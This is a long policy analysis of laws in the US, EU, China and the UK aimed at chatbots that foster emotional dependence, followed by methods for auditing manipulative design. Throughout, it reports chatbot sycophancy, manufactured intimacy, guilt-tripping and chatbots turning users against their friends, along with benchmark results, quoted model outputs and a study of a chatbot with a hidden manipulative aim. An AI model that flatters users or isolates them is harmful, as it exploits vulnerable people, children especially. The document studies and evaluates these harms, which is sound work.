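Training can make a chatbot flatter people without anyone at the company asking for it. New York's law does not require intent, so the company would be responsible for this flattery unless a court accepted its argument about "design features". In California, liability depends on whether the company took reasonable measures to prevent the flattery. A company that had never tested for it would struggle to show that it took such measures, but one that had tested and retrained its model might escape liability even if some flattery remained.

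Washington also uses a reasonable-measures standard, but several of its items cover only statements or praise "designed" to have a certain effect. If a chatbot voiced doubts about a user's friend because the model tends to agree with people, the company could say that nobody designed those statements to isolate the user. A regulator might answer that keeping this tendency after learning of its effects is a design choice, but would need evidence that the company knew about them.

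California's limit on excessive praise might backfire by making users more attached to chatbots, as might a milder setting under the EU proposal, because adults in Kirk and colleagues' trial grew most attached to a moderately warm chatbot.

### When every message is allowed

Suppose a company removes every behaviour on New York's list from its chatbot. A 15-year-old complains that her friend was looking at her phone all through lunch, and the chatbot answers, "It sounds as if she wasn't really listening." The chatbot has not claimed to have feelings or used anything from an earlier session, and it has responded directly to what she said. If she complains most evenings and gets a similar answer each time, she may come to think less of her friend, although each reply is probably lawful.

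A regulator could argue that the replies together encourage her to isolate herself. Washington's wording supports this argument a little because it refers to techniques and outputs in the plural, and the commentary on Mondaq warns companies that borderline techniques become riskier when a chatbot repeats them over sustained interactions. But a list works best when an investigator can point to a specific message, and these replies show only a tendency. New York's attorney general could try to address this with a regulation against, for example, chatbots that consistently side with users against the people in their lives. Checking compliance would require reviewing many conversations.

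California's daily limit addresses gradual influence more directly, because it reduces a child's total exposure whatever the chatbot says. But the two-hour limit is generous. It is more than four times the heaviest daily use in the MIT and OpenAI trial, where adults who chatted longer were lonelier at the end of the month.

### ITIF's objections

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which also opposes the EU's plans on addictive design, criticised earlier drafts of both states' laws in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026). It argues that "sycophancy" is too vague to ban, since users may disagree on whether "please" and "thank you" are polite or sycophantic.

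California's legislators partly addressed this objection. The draft that ITIF quoted covered "excessively sycophantic" responses, while the final law covers excessive praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context". New York broadened its restriction from outputs that "prioritize" flattery or sycophancy in the draft to outputs that "engage in" them in the final law.

ITIF also cites research in *Science* which found that people prefer sycophantic models even when those models give bad advice, and infers that a ban would remove much of what users want from chatbots. The finding supports regulation at least as well, because competition between companies will not get rid of flattery that users prefer even when the chatbot misleads them.

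The lost benefits are a more serious concern. ITIF says that shortages of mental-health professionals affect more than 122 million Americans, and that companion chatbots are available when a child may have nobody else to talk to. New York's law still allows a chatbot to answer a child who asks for help with her feelings, and Kirk and colleagues found no measurable health benefit from a warmer chatbot after a month, though only in adults. But some children may confide only in something that seems friendly, and the memory restriction would make the chatbot start each conversation with no memory of earlier ones.

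Business groups object to the cost and breadth of such rules. Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* complained that an earlier draft covered tutoring programs, language-learning apps and coding assistants, none of which it considers a companionship risk. The final exemptions apply only to tools that cannot discuss other topics. A maths tutor may be less useful if it can't remember that a pupil panics in exams, though it loses little if it stops claiming to have feelings.

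A narrower law, limited to apps sold as friends, might not have covered ChatGPT, which is a general-purpose assistant. Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the state Assembly, defended it in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* by citing Adam Raine, a teenager whose family blames ChatGPT for his suicide.

A California State Assembly committee analysis records similar complaints about Adam's Law. A coalition led by the state's Chamber of Commerce called the law's duties burdensome, and American Innovators Network said they would cost startups disproportionately. The delayed audits for smaller companies partly address the second complaint.

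ITIF would prefer parental controls and a device setting that tells apps when the user is a child, though neither would help lonely adults. Adam's Law uses a version of both, since parents control the defaults and companies can get users' age brackets from a phone's operating system.

The complaint about a patchwork of laws is also fair. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) covered 98 chatbot bills in 34 states. California will let a parent turn on chatbot memory for a child, while New York's restriction has no exception for parents. A company operating in both states must build two versions or give every child the New York one.

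### Could Congress override the state laws?

Congress could replace the differing state laws with a single rule, or block them without putting much in their place. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have done either. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a draft bill by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that would override state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the government block unsafe models. The effect on chatbot laws would depend on each bill's exceptions.

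The US House has passed the KIDS Act, a package of child-safety bills that shares only its name with the EU proposal. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reported that a competing Senate measure made the package's future uncertain. A Senate committee later advanced four proposals of its own, and several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

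President Donald Trump has warned states not to regulate AI. In December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Companies may also challenge the lists in court on free-speech grounds. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and this one called for federal legislation that would leave state child-safety laws alone. If Congress took that approach, New York's list would probably survive, but the reminders that New York and Washington require for adults might not. In that case, the example user would lose even those reminders.

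## Emotional dependence as the trigger: the proposed EU KIDS Act and China's rules

New York's list can fail to cover a chatbot that takes a teenager's side against her friend every evening, because each reply may be lawful on its own. A legislator could instead ban companies from making users emotionally dependent, regardless of which messages cause the dependence. Such a rule would cover emergent vulnerability, which the closed list in Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act leaves out.

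China has had a ban of this kind since 15 July 2026, and it protects adults as well as children. The European Commission proposed one for minors in the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. The Commission took public comments until 26 November, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*, and the European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text. The UK government has a narrower plan about romance and sex.

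### What Article 14 would require

Article 14 of the KIDS Act would apply to AI companions and "general conversational chatbots" that minors can access. Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that providers would have to avoid features and behaviours that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". A provider could therefore break the rule before any child had become dependent, and a regulator would not need to show that the chatbot had distorted anyone's decision.

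The article would also impose more specific duties:

- By default, a chatbot could not use information from a minor's earlier conversations in later ones, except where safety requires it.
- Providers would have to assess the risks before release and monitor them afterwards, although micro and small enterprises would not have to do the monitoring.
- Social networks, video platforms and games could not switch on a built-in chatbot automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it.
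- Children under 13 could use a chatbot only through tools that let a parent enable and control access, as Galissaire (2026), in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, describes.

The proposal would almost certainly cover ChatGPT. Roeingh criticises it for defining companions and general chatbots separately when the same duties apply to both. But applying the same duties means nobody would have to argue about which category a product belongs to. Legislative staff in Virginia also concluded, in the *2026 AI Chatbots Report*, that policy should not distinguish "AI companions" from chatbots that people happen to use for companionship.

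The KIDS Act would benefit adults only incidentally, since its duties apply by default until a provider has established that a user is over 18 (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*). Chatbot providers could establish this by inferring a user's age from her behaviour or bank card details, according to an EU official cited in Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

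The authorities that enforce the AI Act would also supervise chatbots under the KIDS Act. LaCasse, in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*, reports fines of up to 6% of worldwide revenue, but describes the duties as applying only to very large platforms. That is hard to reconcile with Roeingh's account, in which small companies are exempt from monitoring, because they would not need an exemption if the article did not apply to them. So it is unclear what fine a small companion app would face.

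The proposal's treatment of the burden of proof may matter more than the fine. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the proposal reverses the burden, so that platforms must show they are safe by design. If this applies to Article 14, a regulator that suspected a chatbot of causing dependence could ask the company for evidence that it does not.

### When does attachment become dependence?

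Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv. Article 14 is narrower than her statement suggests. Roeingh points out that it leaves companionship and emotional engagement legal and targets only the design choices that can turn them into dependence.

In his view, a child can return to the same chatbot, confide in it and find comfort without obvious harm. The grey area begins when regular use becomes reliance, for example when the chatbot says it is upset that the child is leaving, presents itself as irreplaceable or draws the child away from other people. An investigator could find all three in a chat log. But the chatbot's behaviour doesn't by itself show that the child is dependent, and the same messages may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

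The number of children who count as dependent varies greatly with the definition. In a YouGov survey of 970 French 11- to 17-year-olds, 59% of those who used AI companions said they spent more time on them than they would like. Galissaire warns against reading this as addiction. It may show that use is hard to reduce, but not that chatbots displace other support or do harm. *Intimate Functionality* (McStay, 2026) reports that 7% of teenage users in a UK survey were withdrawing into their relationships with AI, which is closer to displacement. The two surveys asked different people different questions, but a regulator would find a problem in most users by the first measure and in about one in 14 by the second.

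It is also unclear what counts as simulating a relationship. A chatbot that is consistently warm and agreeable can feel like a friend without calling itself one. Roeingh notes that training can produce this manner, and sees a possible gap because Article 14 does not expressly mention training. The gap may be smaller than he suggests, because the words "system behaviours" seem to cover what a chatbot does whatever the cause. A company could not easily excuse flattery by saying that the model had learned it from users' approval.

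### How to test for harm that takes months

A company can quickly check before release whether its chatbot tells users it missed them, but finding out whether children are likely to become dependent on it takes much longer. The trial by Kirk and colleagues shows that a company could vary a chatbot's warmth and follow its users for a month, but the trial's participants were adults. A company that ran the same trial on children would expose some of them to a design it suspected of harming them.

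Such a test would also need many children. Suppose that 2% of children become dependent within a year on a cool version of a chatbot, and 3% on a warm version. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, the company would have to follow about 3,800 children on each version for a year. If only a tenth of the cases had appeared after a month and the company stopped then, it would be comparing 0.2% with 0.3% and would need about 39,000 children on each version.

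Companies would more likely look for early signs of dependence, such as distress when conversations end. That is reasonable, but the trials so far do not show how well a child's distress in the first month predicts dependence a year later, so a company could pass such a test honestly and still release a harmful chatbot.

Monitoring after release suits gradual harm better because the company can follow real users for as long as they stay. It could see who chats late into the night, or who keeps returning after deleting the app. It would have more trouble telling whether a child had stopped meeting her friends, unless she mentioned it in a conversation that the company analysed.

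The exemption for small companies is therefore a serious weakness. EU law usually defines a small enterprise as one with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. A company of this size can run a companion app for many thousands of teenagers by renting a larger company's model. It would have to assess the risks before release, when dependence is hardest to detect, but would not have to check again once children had used the app for months.

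Two Democrats in the US House of Representatives have proposed a similar duty. Whitford (2026) reports that their July bill would require chatbot developers to regularly assess the risk that their products foster emotional dependence, and to disable harmful design features for minors.

### Memory can build attachment and reveal a crisis

A chatbot that remembers a child's argument with her mother, her favourite song and her fear of exams can seem to know her. According to Roeingh's summary of Recital 32, the KIDS Act would restrict memory between conversations because a chatbot can accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns.

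Forgetting has risks too. If a child tells a chatbot one evening that she is thinking about suicide and it remembers nothing the next day, it may treat her as if all were well. Article 14's safety exception is meant for cases like this. As with New York's memory restriction, there is little evidence that forgetting would weaken attachment.

The exception is easy to apply to an explicit statement about suicide, but many warning signs are recognisable only in combination. A teenager might say on Monday that she can't sleep and on Thursday that she has given away her guitar, and neither remark means much alone. To notice the connection, a system has to store and compare children's remarks, including those of the large majority who are in no danger.

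A company could also use the exception as an excuse. If the example user were 15, her chatbot's questions about fears she had mentioned weeks earlier would look like a breach of the memory rule. The company could reply that it was checking on her welfare, and that might be true, since asking a frightened child how she is coping can both protect her and make her more attached to the chatbot.

The company could keep safety checks separate from the chatbot's persona. A second program could review earlier conversations and pass on only a warning that the user may be at risk. The chatbot could then suggest a helpline or a trusted adult without bringing up what she said on Monday. This seems to fit Article 14, which restricts what a chatbot uses in later conversations. But the company would still have to keep a sensitive file on each child, so the separation would address only one of the two concerns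 in Recital 32.

### China's ban covers adults

The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services on 10 April 2026. Digital Policy Alert dates the draft to 27 December 2025. According to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, Article 2 covers services offered to the public in China that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction.

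Work assistants, question-answering tools and customer service bots fall outside the Measures if they do not provide such interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). This leaves some doubt about whether the Measures cover a general-purpose assistant that a user gradually turns into a confidant. A company must carry out a safety assessment before adding emotional features to an existing service, which suggests that regulators will look at what the service does as well as how the company markets it. The law firm thinks the Measures are unlikely to apply to providers based abroad.

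Article 8 contains the ban most relevant to relational influence. It concerns catering excessively to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and damaging their real relationships. In English, Latham & Watkins join the last item to the others with "and", while Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) uses "or". The difference matters because "and" might require a regulator to prove all three, whereas under "or" a chatbot that damages a user's friendships breaks the rule even if she is not dependent on it. In either version, the ban applies to users of every age.

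The same article forbids companies from using emotional manipulation to induce users to make unreasonable decisions that harm their rights and interests. Like Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, this rule requires both a decision and a harm. A separate provision bars companies from designing services to replace real social interaction, control users' psychology or induce addiction.

### Detecting dependence, and two-hour reminders

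China's draft rules would have required companies to monitor users' emotional states and levels of addiction, according to The Decoder's *China proposes rules to combat AI companion addiction*. The final Measures, as summarized by Latham & Watkins, require a company to act when a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction. The company must then show pop-ups saying that the content is AI-generated, and remind the user how long she has been chatting after every two consecutive hours. The summary mentions no separate duty to measure every user's dependence, but a company would have to look for signs of it in order to respond to them.

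The reminders seem too weak to counter gradual influence. Someone who chats for 90 minutes every evening would spend almost 550 hours a year with the chatbot and never trigger the two-hour reminder.

The Measures are stricter about emergencies. If a company detects that a user intends to commit suicide, it must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact, whose details it collects at registration. The final Measures also keep the draft's rule that a service must stop when a user asks to leave. This rule protects adults, unlike the goodbye rules in Washington and Oregon.

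China requires companies to let users copy and delete their chat histories, but does not require companies to erase those histories otherwise. A user could therefore keep the evidence of how a chatbot had influenced her and then delete the company's copy. Companies also need separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information from the chats.

Minors get additional protection. Companies may not offer them virtual partners or family members, and need a guardian's consent to offer other human-like services to children under 14. Companies must also identify minors and move them to a special mode with time limits. Parents can block particular characters and see summaries of their child's use.

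The final rules require guidance on healthy use and prominent warnings for elderly users. The draft would have banned chatbots that simulate elderly users' relatives, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. The final rules also encourage companies to develop companionship services for older people, so officials evidently see benefits in them.

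The legal scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), writing in Sun Yat-sen University's journal, object that the Measures use a single criterion to decide who is vulnerable. They recommend considering people's mental state and testing services for risk in advance. These changes might help a severely depressed 40-year-old, who under the current rules gets the general protections but none of the special ones.

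### Enforcement in China

Companies must file a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores must check that a service has completed its assessment before listing it. The assessment must include how long people use the service. Provincial regulators review the assessments every year, so they may learn about heavy use without waiting for a complaint.

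The fines are small. A company that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). The maximum rises to 200,000 yuan if the violation endangers life or health and causes harm. Regulators can also stop an app from registering new users or order it to close, which would worry most companies far more.

It is still uncertain how strictly regulators will use these powers. Latham & Watkins wrote a week before the Measures took effect and Economic Information Daily two weeks after, and neither names a company that regulators had punished. Both articles are too early to provide much evidence about enforcement.

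### The UK plan and what teenagers use chatbots for

In June 2026 the UK government said it would bar under-18s from "romantic companion" chatbots. McStay, a professor at Bangor University, reports that it also promised to restrict "similar intimate functionalities" on other chatbots, but nobody has yet defined that term. A later summary by the law firm CMS describes a narrow version of the plan, in which chatbots would have to keep children away from features "specifically designed to enable sexually explicit interaction", but teenagers could still use mainstream assistants. The government has said wider measures may follow.

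McStay argues that the plan misses how most teenagers use AI. He and his colleague Vian Bakir surveyed 1,009 UK users of AI companions aged 13 to 18, counting general-purpose assistants as companions if teenagers used them that way. Of these users, 78% reported using ChatGPT. Their main reason was to get advice, while romance and sex came last at around 5%. Just over half had confided something serious or important to an AI.

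These figures support his point that a rule about romance would not cover most confiding. They do not show that the confiding is harmful, and two thirds of the teenagers said AI had no effect on their friendships. Dedicated companions may also carry more risk than general-purpose AI. In the French survey, the share of users who felt they spent too long on a tool was 14 percentage points higher for companions.

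As an alternative, McStay recommends a 2026 standard from the engineering association IEEE, written by a working group he chaired. It treats the appearance of empathy as the risk, whatever the type of chatbot, and recommends that companies look for early signs of dependence and explain to users that the chatbot does not feel anything. The explanation may achieve little by itself, since 77% of the teenagers in his survey already knew this.

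### Could a ban make lonely people lonelier?

Any of these rules could take away someone's only confidant. ITIF prefers parental controls to bans and gives qualified support to the CHATBOT Act, which would let parents customise their children's chatbots. US senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced the bill in April 2026. A parent might sensibly leave a chatbot on for a child who finds it comforting.

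But that depends on parents knowing what their children do. In the French survey, 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, while parents' answers put the figure at 26%. Among children of that age who used generative AI, 14% said they confided in it. Only 32% of parents felt they had enough support to guide their children's use.

The evidence on how losing a chatbot affects people is limited and concerns adults. We can infer little from Zhao and colleagues' trial of giving up AI assistants, or from the grief of Replika's users, about how a lonely 15-year-old would react to losing a chatbot they had confided in for a year.

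The loneliness objection is strongest against China's complete ban on virtual partners and relatives for minors. It is weaker against Article 14, which would let a chatbot comfort a child as long as it did not foster dependence. It is uncertain whether companies can separate the two, because the warmth that comforts a child may also make her dependent.

### How the example user's age changes the result

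| | EU KIDS Act | China's Measures | UK plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Proposal | In force since 15 July 2026 | Government plan |
| Trigger | Simulating a relationship in a way likely to create dependence | Inducing dependence, among other banned practices | Romantic or sexually explicit features |
| General-purpose assistants | Covered | Covered if they provide continuing emotional interaction | Covered for explicit features |
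| The example user as an adult | Protected until the company establishes her age | Protected | Not protected |
| The example user at 15 | Protected | Protected, with extra limits | Probably not protected, because her chatbot is a friend |

Under the KIDS Act, the example user's protection would depend almost entirely on her age. She pays for a yearly subscription, so the company could probably infer from her card that she is an adult and then ignore Article 14. Only the general EU rules would still apply to her, including the proposed Digital Fairness Act's off switch for addictive features. If she were 15, a regulator could challenge the "I missed you" messages, the reminders of old fears and the doubts about her friend together as a design likely to create dependence, without having to prove why she left her club.

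China's rules fit her case as an adult better than any EU or US rule, because damage to real relationships is part of the ban. A Chinese regulator could treat the doubts the chatbot raised about her friend as evidence of a breach, though it would still have to determine whether the chatbot damaged the friendship or the two friends simply drifted apart. Her renewal would be harder to challenge, since paying for an app she enjoyed was not obviously unreasonable. The fines would go to the state, so she would need another law to get her money back.

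Under China's rules, a 15-year-old girl could still have a chatbot friend without her parents' consent, as long as it did not play a partner or relative. The UK plan would probably allow this too, unless the government defines "intimate functionalities" broadly enough to include a chatbot that remembers her fears and says it missed her.

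## Auditing chatbots for manipulative design

If a law bans designs that make users dependent, a regulator still has to show that a particular chatbot has one. An investigator could examine what the chatbot tends to say, how its users change over months, and whether its replies cause those changes. Anyone with an account can study the replies, as researchers did when they audited goodbye messages, but studying the users requires their cooperation or the company's records.

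### The CDT catalogue of 37 dark patterns

In May 2026 the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US civil-liberties group, published *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a detailed list of 37 patterns that an auditor could look for. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) started from research on dark patterns in websites, games and other technology. They kept the patterns that could apply to chatbots and worked out what each would look like in a conversation.

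Most of the 37 concern privacy, misleading information or payments. Several concern relationships:

- Playacting: the chatbot pretends to have memories, feelings or experiences, for example by discussing a film it "watched".
- Sycophancy: it agrees too readily, so that the user likes it more.
- Playing on emotions: it uses guilt or shame to change what the user decides.
- Hyper-personalised manipulation: it tailors emotional cues to one person, for example by mentioning her past loneliness to keep her chatting.

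The chatbot did something like playacting when it told the example user it had missed her, and it possibly followed the last pattern when it brought up her old fears.

The catalogue does not show how common these patterns are. Joshi and colleagues took their examples from published cases and from their own exploratory chats with products such as ChatGPT, Claude, Meta AI and Replika, and they warn that another chat might turn out differently. The catalogue also includes patterns they had not seen in any chatbot, such as threatening to erase its memories unless the user pays. They define dark patterns more broadly than the law does, so a message that matches the catalogue isn't necessarily illegal.

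Joshi and colleagues think companies should never play on users' emotions, but accept that some users want playacting and suggest making it opt-in. They add that a harmless pattern can become harmful when combined with others, as when a user wants an attachment to a chatbot and the company later uses it to sell her something. An auditor who reads only the affectionate messages would miss this harm.

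### How these patterns differ from hidden buttons

Older dark patterns mostly exploit quick errors of judgement. A countdown timer makes an offer seem scarce, and a pre-ticked box works when people leave it ticked. Joshi and colleagues found a similar trick in a ChatGPT pop-up that suggested taking a break. "Keep chatting" was a large black button, while the option to leave was small plain text reading "This was helpful". An auditor can prove this with a screenshot, and the company can fix it by redesigning the buttons.

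In *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, Hiniker, Chen and colleagues define a newer kind of deceptive pattern, one that exploits people's "impulse to build and tend relationships" so that the user serves the product's interests instead of her own. People want to make up after a quarrel, and they tend to confide in someone who confides in them. Friendships form through these habits, so a company can't remove the vulnerability by making a button clearer.

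They describe seven types: baiting users into arguments, isolating them, manufacturing intimacy, endlessly coaxing them to continue, asking them for care, validating them excessively and making them doubt their own judgement. Isolation is closest to the example user's case. Some chatbots offered support while claiming that the user's friends or family would not understand, and one drafted a message to end contact with someone. Baiting is easier to connect to money. One user said that arguments with her chatbot quickly used up her free messages, and she then had to pay.

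The examples come from interviews and chat excerpts from people with AI partners, the complete ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and the researchers' own conversations with Character.AI personas. Hiniker and colleagues do not say how often each type occurred. Their definition is also hard to apply, because a good friend would also say "I'm here if you ever want to talk." They explain how a company could profit from each type, which gives an investigator a motive to look into but does not prove that any company had it.

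### How an automated test works

Reading chats by hand is slow, so researchers have built automated tests, usually called benchmarks. A simple one works like this:

1. The researchers define the behaviour they are looking for.
2. They write prompts that might provoke it, have a language model write more in the same style, and review the results.
3. Each chatbot answers every prompt.
4. Another language model, called the judge, reads each answer and decides whether the behaviour is present.
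5. People check the judge's decisions.

Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, wrote 660 prompts this way to test 14 models for six kinds of dark pattern. Three judge models assessed every answer and found a dark pattern in 48% on average. The category closest to relational influence was "user retention", which covers attempts to foster a sense of friendship with the user, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is. It appeared in 77% of answers to that category's prompts, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B.

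Companies have long since replaced most of these models. The prompts were meant to provoke dark patterns, so the figures don't estimate how the models ordinarily behaved. Kran and colleagues also could not test the private instructions that companies add to their products. In a companion app, those instructions include the persona, so a test of the underlying model could miss much of what makes the app affectionate.

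### What a test of single replies misses

A reply can be part of a harmful pattern without being harmful itself. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes behaviour that becomes worrying only when repeated from behaviour that appears only after several turns.

Suppose that when users complain about their friends, a balanced chatbot sides with the user in 40% of replies and another chatbot does so in 60%. Each reply is acceptable, so a judge that looks for unacceptable replies would give both chatbots a perfect score. If the judge instead recorded whose side each reply took, an auditor would need about 100 replies from each chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. A simple script could collect these by sending each chatbot 100 separate complaints. Single-turn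 tests can therefore measure a tendency if the judge is set up to record it.

Tests of single replies cannot detect a chatbot whose behavior changes during a conversation, so auditors need to test whole conversations. A chatbot might decline to call itself a user's friend in the first message but accept the role in the tenth, after the user has thanked it, confided in it and given it a name.

### Tests with simulated users

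In newer tests, a language model plays the user. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) uses four invented adults, including a recently widowed retiree and a student, who start with an ordinary request. The simulated user then treats the chatbot more and more as a person, grows attached to it, hands decisions over to it, or does all three at once. In a control version, the user does none of these. Each conversation lasts up to 12 turns, and a judge scores every reply from 0, for keeping a boundary, to 3, for actively encouraging the user.

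The researchers ran 800 conversations with eight models that consumers could use for free in April 2026. Anthropic's two models averaged 0.14 and 0.26 across all conversations, including the controls, compared with 0.39 and 0.40 for OpenAI's, 0.80 and 0.82 for Google's, and 0.82 and 0.99 for xAI's. When the simulated users escalated in every way at once, the Grok models and Gemini 3 Flash averaged above 1.5 by the twelfth turn, while both Claude models stayed below 0.5. Gemini 3 Flash told the widower that he was "never 'gone' from my perspective".

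Models from the same company behaved alike regardless of size, so Singh and colleagues suspect that the behavior comes from how companies train their models after the initial learning from text. The sample was small, with two models per company, but the result could still help a regulator where the legal test is whether a company took reasonable measures, because it suggests that competitors have found a way to make chatbots less encouraging.

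The scores depended heavily on the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a 0 to about half of all replies, while GPT-5.2 gave a 0 to only 9%. The two judges ranked the eight models in almost the same order. But their scores led to different conclusions in 10 of the 24 main tests of whether a particular kind of pressure made a model more encouraging, and in seven of those the effects went in opposite directions. If a regulator relied on one judge's scores, the company could use the other's to dispute the finding. No human scored the replies, so nobody knows which judge was more accurate.

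ImpactBench covers newer models and a much wider range of behaviour, from privacy to learning. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues ran 48,540 conversations of up to six turns with ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The models showed desired behaviour in 68.7% of the tests for it, but avoided harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of the tests for that. They were more likely to show behaviour that builds dependence with simulated teenagers than with adults. Most of the outside experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed.

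The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten models tested. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of emotional companionship in Chinese and English, warns that a single judge may favour models from its own family. It also criticises tests that give one score for warmth, because these reward the flattery a good companion should resist. *EIBench* (2026), which tests how models handle a simulated user's emotions, found that current models were better at support and building rapport than at keeping boundaries under pressure from the user.

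### What simulated users can and cannot show

Simulated users let an auditor put every chatbot through the same situation thousands of times. They can also stand in for suicidal or severely dependent people, whom no ethics committee would let researchers expose to a chatbot they suspected of doing harm.

A simulated user cannot become lonelier or leave a club because of a chatbot. Singh and colleagues told their simulated users to keep escalating even if the chatbot objected, and never to have a moment of insight. This makes the comparison between chatbots fair, but it also prevents the chatbot from changing the user, and such changes are what a rule on relational influence would address.

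CoMPASS and ImpactBench also fit the example user's case poorly, because they mainly test how a chatbot responds to pressure from users. Her chatbot told her it had missed her and brought up her fears unprompted, though she had never demanded that it love her. CoMPASS does not test what a chatbot does on its own initiative. In ImpactBench, reviewers found most of the simulated users realistic, but judged that 71% of the conversations they rated put significant or extreme pressure on the chatbot.

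A twelve-turn test also cannot show how a chatbot behaves over ten weeks. In a 36-turn trial, a Grok model ended up calling the user "my beloved", which hints that chatbots go further in longer conversations, but this was a single run. An auditor could learn more by opening accounts in the actual app, with its memory and persona switched on, and having a simulated user chat every evening for ten weeks. That would show whether the chatbot's behaviour changes over time, but not how it affects a person.

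Researchers need real people for that. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 participants asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim set by the researchers. Some saw an interface that flagged manipulative tactics as they appeared and summarised them across the conversation. The beliefs of participants who saw it moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than those of participants who didn't. The study shows that researchers can measure manipulation's effect on people within one conversation. But that chatbot had a specific belief to promote, whereas the example user's chatbot had no known aim beyond pleasing her.

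### Records that could reveal a gradual effect

The best evidence of change over months is probably in the companies' own files.

| Record | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement experiments | Whether a feature made people chat longer or renew | Whether the extra use harmed them |
| Training rewards | Whether training favoured flattery or siding against friends | Whether users changed as a result |
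| Retention data | How use and spending grew, and who tried to leave | What caused the growth |
| Transcripts shared with consent | What the chatbot said before a person changed | How she would have been without it |

Companies routinely test features by giving them to a random group of users. Suppose a companion app lets its chatbot bring up users' old fears with a random half of 20,000 new users. In week one, both halves average 30 minutes a day. By week ten, the half with the feature averages 45 minutes and the other half 32, including users who have left. The feature almost certainly caused the 13-minute gap, which built up gradually. If the company had ended the experiment after a week, its records would show no effect, so an investigator should ask how long each experiment ran.

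Training rewards could help show intent. Many companies train a chatbot with a second model, called a reward model, that scores possible replies. An auditor could give the reward model 1,000 complaints about friends, each with one reply that agrees and one that asks what the friend might have been going through. If the agreeing reply scored higher 800 times, the company could hardly claim that the chatbot's remarks about friends were random. Later training or filters might have corrected the tendency, so the auditor would have to test the finished chatbot too.

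Hiniker and colleagues say companies should never optimise for engagement or attachment. Outsiders could not check compliance with such a rule without records like these, because an affectionate chatbot looks the same whether its makers aimed for long conversations or happy users.

### The privacy of intimate conversations

The example user's chat history would be the best evidence in her case, but it is also what she would least want a stranger to read. It contains her fears and a lot about her friend, who never agreed to be part of an investigation.

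Companies' staff may already read chats for safety work or product development, and users may not realise this. When CDT's researchers asked Meta AI to keep a secret, it replied, "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul". Joshi and colleagues recommend that companies collect less data and keep it for a shorter time, though that would also leave less evidence of gradual influence.

The 85 young people in Hiniker and colleagues' study consented to give researchers every message they had written to ChatGPT, which is more informative than excerpts that participants choose themselves. But people who agree probably have less to hide than those who refuse, and the most dependent users may be the least willing to share.

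A regulator could often audit a chatbot without reading users' chats. Software running on the company's own servers could count how often the chatbot sided against users' friends and whether those users then mentioned their friends less, and send the regulator only the totals. OpenAI has already searched millions of conversations for emotional content in a similar way. The regulator would still need a small number of full histories from volunteers to check that the software labels conversations correctly, and it should not leave that check to the company.

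### Crash tests for chatbots

Most users will never see such records, and companies have few duties to share them. Goutbeek (2026), in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, proposes that an independent body test companion chatbots and publish ratings, as Euro NCAP does for cars. He counts ChatGPT as a companion when people use it for emotional support.

Euro NCAP began in 1997, when EU law required only a basic frontal crash test. It ran harder tests and published the results as star ratings. The Rover 100 got one star, demand collapsed, and its maker stopped producing it. Euro NCAP cannot punish anyone, but car makers compete for stars because buyers, fleet managers and insurers consider them. Goutbeek cites research in which five-star cars had a 23% lower proportion of serious injuries than two-star cars.

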